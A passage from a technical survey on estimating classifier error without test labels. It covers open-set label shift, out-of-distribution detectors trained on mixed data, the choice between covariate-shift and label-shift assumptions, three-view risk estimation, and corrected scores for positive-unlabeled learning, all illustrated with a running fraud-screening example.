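Suppose last year's payments were 80% legitimate and 20% stolen-card fraud. The classifier is wrong on 8% of the legitimate payments and calls 4% of them new. For stolen-card payments, the figures are 13% and 9%. Averaged over last year's mix, these rates give the 9% and 5% used above. If this month's payments are 35% legitimate, 35% stolen-card and 30% scam, and the classifier still detects the same scams, it calls 31.05% of all payments new. The generalized formula gives 0.35 × (0.08 − 0.96) + 0.35 × (0.13 − 0.91) + 0.6895 = 0.1085, which is the true risk. Splitting the 70% of non-scam payments according to last year's 80/20 mix would give 0.0875.

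The evaluator needs each known class's share of the unlabeled pool. Zhang and colleagues estimate each share by kernel embedding, using that class's labeled examples and the pool. They found that the sum of these estimates was about as accurate for θ as a direct estimate, and sometimes more accurate.

### Training on the estimate

Zhang and colleagues train one scoring function for each known class and one for "new", and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. A linear-odd loss again makes the objective convex for linear classifiers. The objective's labeled term falls as each case's true class scores higher relative to "new", while its unlabeled term favors a high score for "new" and low scores for the known classes. For neural networks, they cut the estimate off at zero separately for each scoring function.

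They proved two guarantees. First, a classifier whose surrogate risk is close to the lowest possible also has an error rate close to the lowest possible. With the squared loss, the gap in error rate is at most the square root of twice the gap in surrogate risk, so a gap of 0.005 in surrogate risk allows a gap of at most 0.10 in error rate. The second guarantee bounds the difference between the trained classifier's surrogate risk and the lowest in its family. For kernel classifiers of limited size, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in the size of both the labeled and the unlabeled sample, and grows with the number of known classes. As with PU learning, it is of little use for networks that can fit anything.

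### Experiments with unseen classes

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on nine data sets, each time treating a random half of the classes as unseen. They used 500 labeled cases of known classes, 1,000 unlabeled cases and 1,000 test cases. Their main measure was macro-F1. For each class, including "new", it combines the share of the class's cases that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's answers for that class that are right. It then averages the results over all classes. The method beat all six rivals on eight data sets, leading the best of them by between 1 point on image segments and 23 points on vehicle sensor data. On the ninth, handwritten digits recorded with a pen, it scored 88.4 against the best rival's 89.9.

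The comparison favored Zhang and colleagues' method. Four of the competing methods used no unlabeled data, and several ran with default settings because they provided no way to measure performance on the test distribution. Zhang and colleagues could tune their method using the unbiased risk estimate, which is an advantage of having such an estimate.

They also trained neural networks on pictures from ten classes, six known and four unseen. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen picture from an unseen class gets a higher "new" score than one from a known class. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. On CIFAR-10 the method reached 85.2%, while no rival exceeded 69.9%. On the other two data sets it was level with the best rival. The rivals' figures came from an earlier paper, and those methods had not used any unlabeled pictures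 of the unseen classes.

The choice of θ complicates the CIFAR-10 result. The true value was 0.6, since all ten classes were equally common in the pool, but Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.6 to 0.9 and kept the one with the lowest training loss.

| AUC, percent | Best rival | Method as reported | θ fixed at 0.6 (true) | θ fixed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
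| CIFAR-10 | 69.9 | 85.2 | 55.5 | 84.9 |
| SVHN | 91.0 | 91.2 | 78.0 | 90.2 |

The CIFAR-10 network was barely better than guessing with the true share. Zhang and colleagues observed that a larger θ helped networks converge. But a search for the lowest estimated risk tends to pick the largest candidate share whether or not it helps, as it did for the class prior in PU learning. A value that helps training can also make a risk estimate badly wrong. For the evaluator's classifier, using 0.9 instead of 0.7 gives an estimated risk of −0.074.

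The experiment testing the generalized condition used five known digits. They were equally common in the labeled data, but in the unlabeled pool the most common digit was up to almost six times as frequent as the rarest. Methods that ignored this change in frequencies lost much of their accuracy. The generalized method was the most accurate when the change was large and about as accurate as the others when the frequencies stayed the same.

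Three years later, Shu and colleagues reported higher accuracy than this method on all ten of their data sets, for example 87.3% against 83.5% on SVHN. They used a different loss, and when the new-class part fell below zero, they added an adjustable penalty instead of cutting the estimate off. *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Partial Label Learning with Augmented Classes* (2024) extends the approach to training data in which each case has several candidate labels, only one of which is correct.

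### Open-set label shift

The generalized condition is the same assumption as open-set label shift. Ordinary label shift is the special case with no new class. In *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) illustrated the assumption with a diagnostic system that encounters COVID-19 for the first time, and asked when the data determine the class shares.

Without a further assumption, the data don't determine θ or the risk. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that extends the relabeling argument for PU data. If half of every known class, chosen at random, is relabeled as new, the unlabeled data and the distribution of each known class stay the same, but the evaluator's θ falls from 0.70 to 0.35 and her classifier's risk rises from 0.098 to 0.399.

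Garg and colleagues proved that the class shares in the test data can be identified only if there is a region of inputs where no new cases occur and the known classes can be told apart statistically. This is not sufficient, because two such regions can imply different shares. Either of two stronger conditions is sufficient. Under strong positivity, each known class has some inputs that it shares with no other class, known or new. Under separability, the new class shares no inputs with any known class.

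Strong positivity makes the class shares simple to calculate. Suppose 25% of legitimate payments are standing orders, which no fraud resembles, and 40% of stolen-card frauds are a kind of withdrawal abroad that no other payment resembles. If standing orders make up 8.75% of this month's payments and those withdrawals make up 14%, the share of legitimate payments is 0.0875/0.25 = 0.35 and the share of stolen-card frauds is 0.14/0.40 = 0.35, which leaves 0.30 for the scam.

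Each division is a separate PU problem, in which lookalikes again push the estimate up, and the errors add up in the remainder. With 50 known classes, overestimating each share by 0.6 percentage points would reduce the estimated share of a new class from 30% to zero.

Garg and colleagues' method, PULSE, avoids most of this accumulation:

1. Train a classifier on the known classes.
2. Estimate each known class's share of the pool with best-bin estimation, and keep only the relative sizes of the shares.
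3. Resample the labeled data to match those relative sizes.
4. Treat all the resampled data as positives in a single PU problem, which gives the share of the new class and a second classifier that separates known from new.
5. Multiply the two classifiers' probabilities. If a payment has a 0.6 probability of being known, and a known payment like it has a 0.9 probability of being legitimate, it is legitimate with probability 0.54 and new with probability 0.40.

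The table compares PULSE with solving one PU problem per class. The error is the absolute error in the estimated share of the new class. The true share ranged from 0.22 to 0.64.

| Data | Error, separate problems | Error, PULSE | Accuracy, separate problems | Accuracy, PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 83.6% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.298 | 0.078 | 36.3% | 63.4% |
| Entity30 (photographs) | 0.394 | 0.054 | 50.7% | 58.0% |
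| Newsgroup posts | 0.373 | 0.061 | 52.1% | 62.2% |
| Mouse cells | 0.307 | 0.058 | 85.9% | 87.8% |
| Breast tumor tissue | 0.059 | 0.054 | 75.6% | 79.1% |
| Skin diseases | 0.313 | 0.043 | 46.0% | 48.9% |

PULSE had the lower error throughout, although on CIFAR-100 a simpler method, a classifier trained to tell labeled from unlabeled images, had an even lower error (0.046). These errors are still large for risk estimation, since an error of 0.054 in θ would change the evaluator's estimate by 0.046, almost half of her classifier's risk.

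Like best-bin estimation, PULSE needs nearly pure top bins. Liu and colleagues tested it on overlapping normal distributions, with three known classes and one new class. Its estimates for one known class were 12.5% too high on average, regardless of how many times they repeated the simulation.

Liu and colleagues' own method allows classes to overlap but restricts their shape. It assumes the density of each class, including the new one, equals that of a reference class multiplied by exp(α + β·φ(x)), where φ(x) is a chosen list of features and α and β differ by class. Normal distributions with the same spread fit this form. If part of the known classes is moved into the new class, the new class becomes a mixture that does not fit this form, so the relabeling argument no longer applies. The method estimates the class shares by maximum likelihood and gives confidence intervals for them, which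 they believe are the first valid ones for this problem.

In the simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true share between 93.3% and 95.1% of the time. On a data set of mobile phones in four price bands, the most expensive band was the new class, with a true share of 0.40. The method estimated 0.414, with an interval from 0.387 to 0.442. PULSE's estimate of 0.388 was slightly closer, but it estimated the shares of the known bands as 0.112, 0.133 and 0.368 when each was 0.20. The simulated data satisfied the model exactly, and Liu and colleagues leave the cases of a wrong model and of data with very many features to later work.

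### Detectors trained on mixed data

A user who only wants to detect unfamiliar inputs doesn't need to estimate θ. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same mixture and calls the unlabeled part "wild" data because it accumulates whenever a classifier is in use. Its method, WOODS, trains a detector to flag as many wild inputs as possible as new, while limiting how many labeled known cases it flags as new and how many it misclassifies.

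This works because the share of wild data that the detector labels as new is a weighted sum of its false alarm rate on known cases and its detection rate on new ones. If the false alarm rate is fixed, a higher share means more detections. Suppose another classifier also labeled 5% of known payments as new, but 32% of this month's payments instead of 30%. It would detect more of the scam, whatever the value of θ. However, the evaluator needs θ to calculate what proportion of the scam either classifier detects. With θ = 0.7, hers detects (0.30 − 0.7 × 0.05)/0.30 = 88%.

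The guarantee for WOODS weakens when new cases are rare, because its error term is proportional to 1/(1 − θ). In tests with CIFAR-100 as the known data, Katz-Samuels and colleagues set the detector to accept 95% of known images. The rate at which it accepted unfamiliar images was then 48 percentage points lower than that of a strong method trained on known images alone.

Later detectors kept the mixture but changed the training. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) describes one that picks out likely outliers in the wild data and then trains on them. Its tests mixed 10% unfamiliar images into the wild data and measured detection on images from the same source, which is easier than detecting something the wild data did not contain. *LoD* (2025) and *Medix* (2025) use the same mixture formula. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applied WOODS to photographs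 of plant diseases and rated WOODS's assumption about the available data the most realistic of all the methods compared. But about half of the wild data were unfamiliar images, which makes the error term five times smaller than at 10%. Those images came from ImageNet-O, a general collection of photographs, and a new plant disease would presumably be harder to tell from the known ones.

### When the known classes look different

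All of these methods except CoLOR, described below, rely on the known classes looking the same as they did in training. Suppose legitimate customers and card thieves both switch to a new payment app, and the classifier now calls 15% of known payments new instead of 5%. The extra 10% were payments that it used to classify correctly. Its error on known classes is therefore 19%, and its true risk is 0.7 × 0.19 + 0.035 = 0.168. It now calls 37% of the pool new, and the evaluator, still using last year's figures, calculates

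0.7 × (0.09 − 0.95) + 0.63 = 0.028.

The estimate falls as the classifier gets worse, because the formula counts the additional false alarms as detected scams. In this example she can tell that something is wrong, because the estimate implies that the classifier missed −3.5% of payments, which is impossible. With a smaller change, from 5% to 7%, she would get no such warning, and her estimate would be 0.084 when the true risk was 0.112.

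Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, proved that strong positivity no longer helps once the known classes can change in this way. For every algorithm there is a case where strong positivity holds and some classifier makes no errors, yet the algorithm's expected error is at least 50%. This happens because an input unlike anything in the training data could belong to a new class or be a new form of a known class, and the unlabeled data are the same either way.

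CoLOR therefore assumes that some classifier separates the new class perfectly, and that every kind of known case in the test data also occurred in training, though perhaps in different proportions. Payments from an app that did not exist last year would violate the second assumption. CoLOR trains detectors for several possible sizes of the new class at once. Among those that label fewer than 1% of held-out known cases as new, it keeps the one that labels the largest share of the test pool as new.

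An ordinary classifier trained to tell labeled from unlabeled cases can learn how the known classes have changed instead of learning to recognize the new class, especially when the new class is small. In a simplified model with normally distributed data and more parameters than training cases, Chaudhari and colleagues proved that under certain conditions such a classifier has an AUC below 50%, while a constrained one exceeds 90%. CoLOR significantly outperformed existing methods in their tests on photographs of scenes and on product reviews, where the new class averaged about 7% of the test data. The known scenes differed from those in training in their mix of subtypes, and the reviews of known products differed in whether they were positive or negative.

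CoLOR finds the new cases but does not measure the classifier's errors on the known ones, and those errors may have changed along with the mix of subtypes. For the known cases, Chaudhari and colleagues refer to existing work on adapting classifiers to known classes whose distribution has changed.

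## From 2022: when the assumed kind of change is wrong

Label shift assumes that frauds still look as they did when the evaluator measured her screen's error rates. Suppose fraudsters have changed their methods. The screen now catches 70% of frauds, down from 85%, and half of all payments are frauds. It still flags 10% of legitimate payments, so it flags 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 40% of all payments. It would flag the same share if 40% of payments were frauds and its error rates had not changed. Inverting last year's confusion matrix therefore gives a fraud share of 40% and a risk of 0.12, but the true risk is 0.20.

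| Of 10,000 payments | Estimate under label shift | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 3,400 | 3,500 |
| Frauds missed | 600 | 1,500 |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 600 | 500 |
| Legitimate payments passed | 5,400 | 4,500 |
| All flagged payments | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Errors | 1,200 | 2,000 |

Nothing in her calculation looks wrong. The estimated fraud share is a possible value, and the standard deviation of the risk estimate is about 0.009, a ninth of the actual error. Even if she is sure that the false positive rate is still 0.10, a flagged share of 0.40 implies only that R = 0.8π − 0.2. The risk could be 0.067, if a third of payments are frauds and the screen catches them all, or 0.60, if every payment is a fraud and the screen catches 40% of them.

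The catch rate could have fallen for different reasons. Perhaps the screen has always caught 95% of large frauds and 65% of small ones, and large frauds have gone from two-thirds of the total to one-sixth. Or perhaps one fraud in five now imitates a legitimate payment perfectly. The screen then catches 85% of the other 4,000 frauds and flags 10% of the 1,000 imitators, again catching 3,500 in total. In this second case, the pool contains 4,000 payments that look like last year's frauds and 6,000 that look like last year's legitimate payments. Label shift with a fraud share of 40% would produce the same mix of inputs, so no calculation on the inputs can distinguish it from imitation.

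### Covariate shift or label shift

The evaluator may not know which of the two standard assumptions to make. In last year's pool, 10% of payments were clear (all frauds), 18% were mixed (five-ninths of them frauds) and 72% were ordinary (all legitimate). The screen flagged every clear payment, 70% of the mixed ones and one in 30 of the ordinary ones. This month the shares are 20%, 26% and 54%.

Label shift explains these shares exactly, with fraud at 40% of payments and a risk of 0.12. Covariate shift explains them too. If five-ninths of mixed payments are still frauds, as covariate shift assumes, then fraud is at 0.20 + 0.26 × 5/9 = 34% of payments. The screen is wrong on 47.8% of mixed payments and one in 30 ordinary ones, so its risk is 0.124 + 0.018 = 0.142. Both assumptions fit last year's labels and this month's payments.

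Garg and colleagues made this argument in their 2022 paper on predicting accuracy. They take any two labelings of the test inputs that fit the data, and build a classifier that answers "negative" wherever the first labeling has more positives than the second and "positive" wherever it has fewer. This classifier makes more errors under the first labeling than under the second, so the data cannot determine its accuracy. Therefore no method can be right for every classifier under both covariate shift and label shift.

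In their example with two normal distributions, they make the stronger claim that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier. This is incorrect because one term in the proof has the wrong sign. If the classes are equally common in training and the classifier's threshold lies halfway between their means, the two errors are equal. The fraud screen would likewise have a risk of 0.148 under both assumptions if it flagged exactly half of the mixed payments. The general result still holds because it requires only one classifier for which the errors differ.

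Garg and colleagues also relax both assumptions. They assume only that label shift or covariate shift holds for some summary of the input that contains everything relevant to the label. Payments could then change in any way that the summary does not capture, but the evaluator has to know that such a summary exists.

The 2026 result on prediction sets rests on a similar pair of worlds. Suppose a rule must list the true class for at least 90% of the cases in every class. In one world, all 2,000 frauds are in a group of typical-looking payments. In the other, another 500 payments that don't look like frauds are also frauds. The rule may miss at most 250 of the 2,500 frauds in the second world, so it must list "fraud" for at least 250 of those 500 payments. In the first world all of those listings are unnecessary, but the rule can't avoid them because the payments look the same in both worlds.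 The problem need not arise under label shift. Han and colleagues simulated that case and found that rules set separately for each class on the old labels stayed close to the intended reliability.

### Three independent views

A method can drop the link to the training data and assume something about the test data alone. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, assume that each input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent of one another within each class. The test distribution may be very different from the training distribution. Their method relies on the idea that three independent sources of evidence will usually agree only when they are right, which Dawid and Skene used in 1979 to estimate the error rates of human observers.

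Suppose the evaluator has two more detectors besides the screen, each using separate information about a payment. The screen's catch rate has fallen because of a data fault that makes the screen equally likely to miss any fraud. The screen flags 40% of payments, the second detector 50% and the third 60%. If their flags were independent, 20% of payments would be flagged by both the screen and the second detector. The actual share is 29%, an excess of 0.09, and the other two pairs have the same excess.

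Write J₁, J₂ and J₃ for the detectors' values of Youden's J. Independence within each class implies that the excess for the first two detectors is

c₁₂ = π(1 − π)J₁J₂,

and similarly for the other pairs. For all three together, take each detector's flag (1 or 0) minus its flagged share, multiply the three differences and average over the payments:

m = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)J₁J₂J₃.

The evaluator can measure the left sides without labels. Dividing m by the square root of c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃ cancels J₁, J₂ and J₃ and leaves (1 − 2π)/√(π(1 − π)). If 25.5% of the payments are flagged by all three detectors, m is 0, so π is 0.50. Then J₁² = c₁₂c₁₃/(c₂₃π(1 − π)) = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, and J₁ is 0.60. The screen's true positive rate is 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.70, and its false positive rate is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.10. The estimated risk is 0.20, which is correct.

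Steinhardt and Liang's general method handles any number of classes and losses other than the error rate. They require a loss of the form A(x) − Σᵥ fᵥ(xᵥ, y), where A depends only on the input and each fᵥ on one view and the label. The log loss has this form if the model adds up its scores from the three views before converting them to probabilities. Let hᵥ be the list of view v's scores for all the classes, and mᵥⱼ its average over cases of class j. With ⊗ for the table of all products of two or three lists, the moment equations are

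E[hᵥ] = Σⱼ πⱼ mᵥⱼ,

E[hᵥ ⊗ h_w] = Σⱼ πⱼ mᵥⱼ ⊗ m_wⱼ for two different views v and w,

E[h₁ ⊗ h₂ ⊗ h₃] = Σⱼ πⱼ m₁ⱼ ⊗ m₂ⱼ ⊗ m₃ⱼ.

Unlabeled data supply the left sides, and tensor decomposition, a standard technique, solves for the class shares and the averages. The risk is then the average of A minus the sum, over classes and views, of πⱼ times the average score that view v gives class j in cases of class j.

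The equations don't determine which class is which. A screen that catches 10% of frauds and flags 70% of legitimate payments, with a risk of 0.80, fits the evaluator's data equally well. Steinhardt and Liang choose the naming of the classes that gives the lowest risk. This is correct if the model agrees better with the true labels than with any reshuffling of them. The number of unlabeled cases needed doesn't depend on the size of the input or the model, but in practice it grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes. It also becomes very large when a class is rare or when the views barely distinguish two classes.

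To test the method, they built images that satisfy the assumption by combining three pictures of the same handwritten digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 such images, then changed the brightness of each pixel in 10,000 test images according to its distance from the center, making the distortion progressively stronger. They report that the estimates of the log loss were accurate at every level of distortion. When they used the method for training, the new model did worse than the original under slight distortion but far better under strong distortion. Because they built the images to have three independent views, the experiment tests the calculation, not how often real data have such views.

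A little dependence is enough to bias the estimate. If the screen and the second detector share a data source, so that their flags have a correlation of 0.11 among frauds and 0.17 among legitimate payments, the excess c₁₂ rises from 0.09 to 0.11 and the estimated risk falls from 0.20 to 0.17, because the method counts their shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. The method fails completely with the imitators, which look legitimate in all three views. It counts them as legitimate and returns a fraud share of 40% and a risk of 0.12.

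Steinhardt and Liang partly relax the independence assumption for classes made up of several kinds, such as different ways of writing the digit 4. The views need only be independent within each kind, provided that the scores distinguish the kinds. They call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their method and leave open whether the risk can be estimated when the views are somewhat dependent. With only two views, the risk cannot be determined exactly, but they think an upper bound probably exists.

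### Estimators compared across kinds of change

Controlled experiments show how much error a wrong assumption causes. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, tested six ways of estimating the share of positive reviews on Amazon, training on 5,000 reviews at a time and testing on samples of 500. They simulated label shift by changing the share of positive reviews, and covariate shift by training on reviews of electronics and testing on reviews of books. The table gives average absolute errors in the estimated share.

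| Estimator | Share of positives changes by 50 points | Electronics to books, both 50% positive | Electronics to books, positives rise from 50% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of predicted positives | 0.167 | 0.107 | 0.231 |
| Count corrected by error rates | 0.089 | 0.147 | 0.225 |
| Average probability | 0.160 | 0.065 | 0.213 |
| Average probability, corrected | 0.036 | 0.109 | 0.190 |
| Matching of score histograms | 0.030 | 0.142 | 0.188 |
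| Iterative method of Saerens and colleagues | 0.024 | 0.200 | 0.236 |

The iterative method is the most accurate under prior shift but the least accurate under covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the old probabilities are still right for each input, so their plain average gives the correct share of positives, and adjusting them for a change in priors only adds error. For the evaluator's payments, the plain average would be 34%, which is correct if the shift is covariate, and the iterative method would return 40%, which is correct if the priors changed.

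The second and third columns show the most extreme change of product. In a milder test, the share of book reviews differed half as much between training and test. Every estimator's error was at most 0.03 when the share of positives stayed the same. When positives also rose from 50% to 75%, the iterative method's error was 0.031 and the plain average's was 0.113. Label-shift methods are therefore better for a user who expects a large change in class shares and a modest change in the inputs, even though their assumption is false.

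González and colleagues also made positive book reviews more or less common while keeping everything else the same, much as small frauds might become more common among all frauds. They give plankton counts as a real example, because biologists group many species into a few classes and one species can multiply. If the labeled data recorded the species, this would be ordinary label shift with more classes. In the book-review test, the corrected estimators got worse. The two uncorrected ones got better, but only because the classifier's weakness on one category happened to offset their usual bias. Another test changed the meaning of "positive", for example from at least three stars to at least four. All six estimators failed more badly the further apart the two definitions were.

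These errors are in class shares, and they affect a risk calculated from known error rates far less than one estimated from PU data.

Many researchers predict accuracy directly from a classifier's confidence. Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), finds the confidence level below which the share of labeled cases equals the error rate. For the fraud screen, 11% of last year's payments would fall below that level. If 16% of this month's payments do, ATC estimates the risk at 0.16. After calibration, the version of ATC based on entropy was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on newly collected ImageNet photographs, compared with 6.0 for averaging the confidence. But on a set of 17 kinds of living things, the error of its estimates rose from 4.2 points to 11.4 when the test pictures showed subgroups that had not appeared in training. Averaging the confidence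 was off by 26.1 points on those pictures.

ATC implicitly assumes that the share of examples below its confidence threshold still equals the error rate after the change. Garg and colleagues made ATC overstate accuracy by narrowing the range of the feature that determines the label.

Moreo compared ATC with two other predictors of accuracy under covariate shift and label shift. DoC (difference of confidence) learns from held-out samples how accuracy varies with average confidence. LEAP solves linear equations based on class shares estimated assuming label shift. For covariate shift, Moreo trained three language models on film or business reviews and tested them on increasing proportions of reviews from another site. For label shift, test samples from ten tabular data sets ranged from no positives to all positives. The table gives average absolute errors in predicted accuracy.

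| Method | Covariate shift (18 combinations of model and review sites) | Label shift (logistic regression, ten data sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on old labeled data | 0.050 | 0.116 |
| ATC | 0.038 | 0.073 |
| DoC | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| LEAP | 0.049 | 0.045 |

Under covariate shift, LEAP was hardly better than assuming that nothing had changed. DoC did well in both settings, but for the label-shift tests Moreo had trained it on samples with varied class shares, made by the same procedure as the test samples. For estimating class shares, the rankings nearly reversed. Averaging the probabilities from TransCal, a calibration method for covariate shift, was the best approach under covariate shift but had the worst average rank of 13 under label shift.

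### Known positives that are not typical

The PU risk estimator makes its own assumption about sameness, that the known frauds are typical of the frauds in the pool. Customers may notice large frauds more often than small ones. Return to the original pool, where fraud is at 20%, two-thirds of frauds are large and the screen catches 85% overall. If 360 of the 400 known frauds are large, the screen catches 92% of them, and the evaluator calculates

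0.20 × 0.08 − 0.20 × 0.92 + 0.25 = 0.082

instead of 0.11. In general the estimate is off by 2π times the true catch rate minus the catch rate among known frauds, so it is too low whenever people report the easily caught frauds more often.

A classifier trained on such data misses the rarely reported frauds. Small frauds are a third of all frauds but only a tenth of the known ones, so the estimated probability that a payment is a small fraud is 0.3 times its true value. If 90% of the payments of some type are small frauds, the classifier estimates 0.27 and labels them legitimate.

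The usual correction weights each known fraud by its propensity, e(x), the probability that someone reports a fraud with input x. Elkan and Noto's labeling rate c is the case where this probability is the same for all frauds. Suppose that the 400 reports concern the 10,000 payments themselves. The pool has 1,333 large frauds and 667 small ones, so the propensities are 27% and 6%. Each known fraud stands for 1/e(x) frauds, and the risk estimate is

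R = (1/n) × {Σ over known frauds of [ℓ(h(x), +1) − ℓ(h(x), −1)]/e(x) + Σ over all n payments of ℓ(h(x), −1)}.

The screen catches 342 of the 360 known large frauds and 26 of the 40 small ones. The first sum is −324/0.27 − 12/0.06 = −1,400 and the second is 2,500, so there are an estimated 1,100 errors and the estimated risk is 0.11. The weights also give the number of frauds, 360/0.27 + 40/0.06 = 2,000, so the evaluator doesn't need a separate estimate of the prior.

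She needs the propensities, but her data don't contain them. A classifier that separates reported from unreported payments estimates the probability that a payment is a fraud multiplied by the probability that someone reports it if it is. If 6% of payments of some type are reported, all of them could be frauds with 6% reported, or half could be frauds with 12% reported. If she assumed a propensity of 10% instead of 6% for small frauds, she would estimate the risk at 0.118. If nobody ever reports some kind of fraud, its propensity is zero, and no weight can make up for its absence from the reports.

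Unequal weights also increase the variance. Here each small fraud counts 4.5 times as much as a large one, so the 400 frauds are about as informative as 250 equally weighted ones. An audit could measure the propensities, but 1,000 randomly chosen payments would include only about 67 small frauds. Customers would have reported about four of those, too few to estimate the propensity for small frauds precisely.

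If the known frauds are simply out of date, the evaluator can use Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, which assumes that the legitimate payments have stayed the same. In the example at the start of this section, it gives the correct risk of 0.20, but only if she knows that the fraud share is now 50%. If she uses 40%, the estimate is 0.12 again. Each error of 0.01 in the share changes the estimate by 0.008.

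### Checks and what they miss

One check, due to Tasche, compares the fraud shares implied by any two classifiers, which should be equal under label shift. Suppose a second screen flagged 12% of legitimate payments last year and caught 96% of large frauds and 78% of small ones, or 90% overall. If small frauds have become much more common, it now catches 81% of frauds and flags 46.5% of payments. The evaluator would get a fraud share of (0.465 − 0.12)/0.78 = 44% from this screen and 40% from the original one. With last year's 2,000 labels, the standard deviation of the difference due to sampling error is at most about 0.018, so a gap of 0.042 is a reasonable warning that label shift does not hold. But if the catch rate has fallen because of imitators, both screens give 40%, as would any other, so the check can't detect the change.

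A test on the inputs themselves is more thorough. Under label shift, the clear payments must make up 0.5π of the pool, the mixed ones 0.1 + 0.4π and the ordinary ones 0.9(1 − π). If 25% of payments are clear and 22% are mixed, the fraud share would have to be 50% to match the clear payments and 30% to match the mixed ones, so the evaluator can reject label shift. Her actual shares of 20%, 26% and 54% fit label shift exactly. They would also fit covariate shift, which would make the risk 0.142, or imitators, which would make it 0.20.

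Passing the test therefore doesn't establish label shift, and a rejection doesn't provide an estimate of the classifier's risk. With a large enough pool, the test will also reject label shift over differences too small to matter. According to González and colleagues, no general method reliably identifies the type of change.

She could also calculate the risk under each assumption and compare the results, but they can be close even when both are wrong. Here label shift gives 0.12 and covariate shift gives 0.142, while the true risk with imitators is well outside that range.

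Some methods decline to answer when the evidence is insufficient. Han and colleagues mention testable learning, which gives a guarantee only if the old and new samples pass a test designed for the problem. A test that uses no new labels still cannot detect a change that affects only the labels. Their own procedure uses an audit of labeled cases from the new population. If the audit has too few cases from a class, the procedure lists that class as a possibility for every input, which is safe but uninformative. To avoid this with two classes, 90% reliability in each and 95% confidence, it needs at least 42 labeled cases per class. If 20% of payments are frauds, finding 42 frauds takes about 210 random labels. Precise thresholds require more labels, and the total grows in proportion to K log K/ε² for K classes and a tolerance of ε.

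Checking one suspicious estimate takes fewer labels. If the evaluator labeled 180 random payments, she would have about a 90% chance of rejecting a risk of 0.12 when the true risk is 0.20. About 60 labels would do as well if she sampled only payments that the screen has passed, because label shift implies that 10% of those are frauds when the true figure is 25%. But the audit needs correct labels, and an analyst may be unable to tell a perfect imitator from a legitimate payment. The evaluator then has to wait for the customer to complain.

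## 2017 to 2025: choosing and scoring classifiers without known negatives

Besides risk, people score classifiers by precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive), accuracy (one minus the error rate) and how well they rank cases. All of these scores require known negatives. Researchers who have only known positives and an unlabeled pool often calculate them by treating the whole pool as negative, which penalizes a classifier for every positive it finds in the pool.

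### Scores computed against the pool

Suppose the fraud evaluator counts all 10,000 unlabeled payments as legitimate. The screen flags 340 of her 400 known frauds and 2,500 payments in the pool, so its precision appears to be 340/2,840 = 0.12. In fact, 1,700 of the 2,500 payments flagged in the pool are frauds, a precision of 0.68. The uncorrected figure also depends on how many known frauds she has collected, and with 4,000 it would be 0.58 for the same screen.

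*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) derives corrections for the false positive rate, precision and ranking scores. *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning* (Ramola, Jain and Radivojac, 2019) adds corrections for accuracy, balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates), the F-measure (the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate) and a correlation coefficient. The corrections use the class prior and the same mixture equation as the PU risk estimator. With t for the true positive rate, f for the false positive rate and q for the flagged share of the pool, the corrections give these results for the screen.

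| Measure | Pool counted as legitimate | Correction | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.25 | (q − πt)/(1 − π) | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.12 | πt/q | 0.68 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 2πt + 1 − q − π | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | (1 + t − f)/2 | 0.875 |
| F-measure | 0.21 | 2πt/(π + q) | 0.76 |

Uncorrected accuracy can rank a useless screen above a good one. A screen that flags nothing is counted as right on all 10,000 unlabeled payments and wrong on only the 400 known frauds, so it scores 0.96, while the real screen scores 0.75. Ramola and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation in which 30% of cases were positive and 10% had labels. Uncorrected accuracy peaked at 0.90, at a threshold so high that the classifier flagged almost nothing and had a true accuracy of 0.70. The best threshold had a true accuracy of 0.86.

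Balanced accuracy is more reliable for choosing a threshold. If the known positives really are positive, counting unlabeled examples as negatives multiplies its distance from 0.5 by 1 − π for every classifier, so the threshold with the highest uncorrected balanced accuracy also has the highest true balanced accuracy. In the simulation, both peaked at the same threshold, the uncorrected at 0.67 and the true at 0.84.

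The labels themselves may be wrong. If 5% of the evaluator's reported frauds were honest mistakes by customers, the screen would flag 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 81.25% of them, and she would estimate a risk of 0.125 instead of 0.11. Jain and colleagues correct for this too. If a share β of the labeled cases are truly positive and the screen flags a share s of them,

t = [(1 − π)s − (1 − β)q]/(β − π),

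which gives (0.65 − 0.0125)/0.75 = 0.85. The evaluator now needs to know β as well as π.

### Ranking without a prior

The area under the curve (AUC) compares the scores of a random positive and a random negative. Suppose the evaluator compares a known fraud with a random payment from the pool instead. With probability π that payment is also a fraud, and each of the two is equally likely to have the higher score. Otherwise it is legitimate, and the known fraud wins with probability AUC. Therefore

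AUC against the pool = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC.

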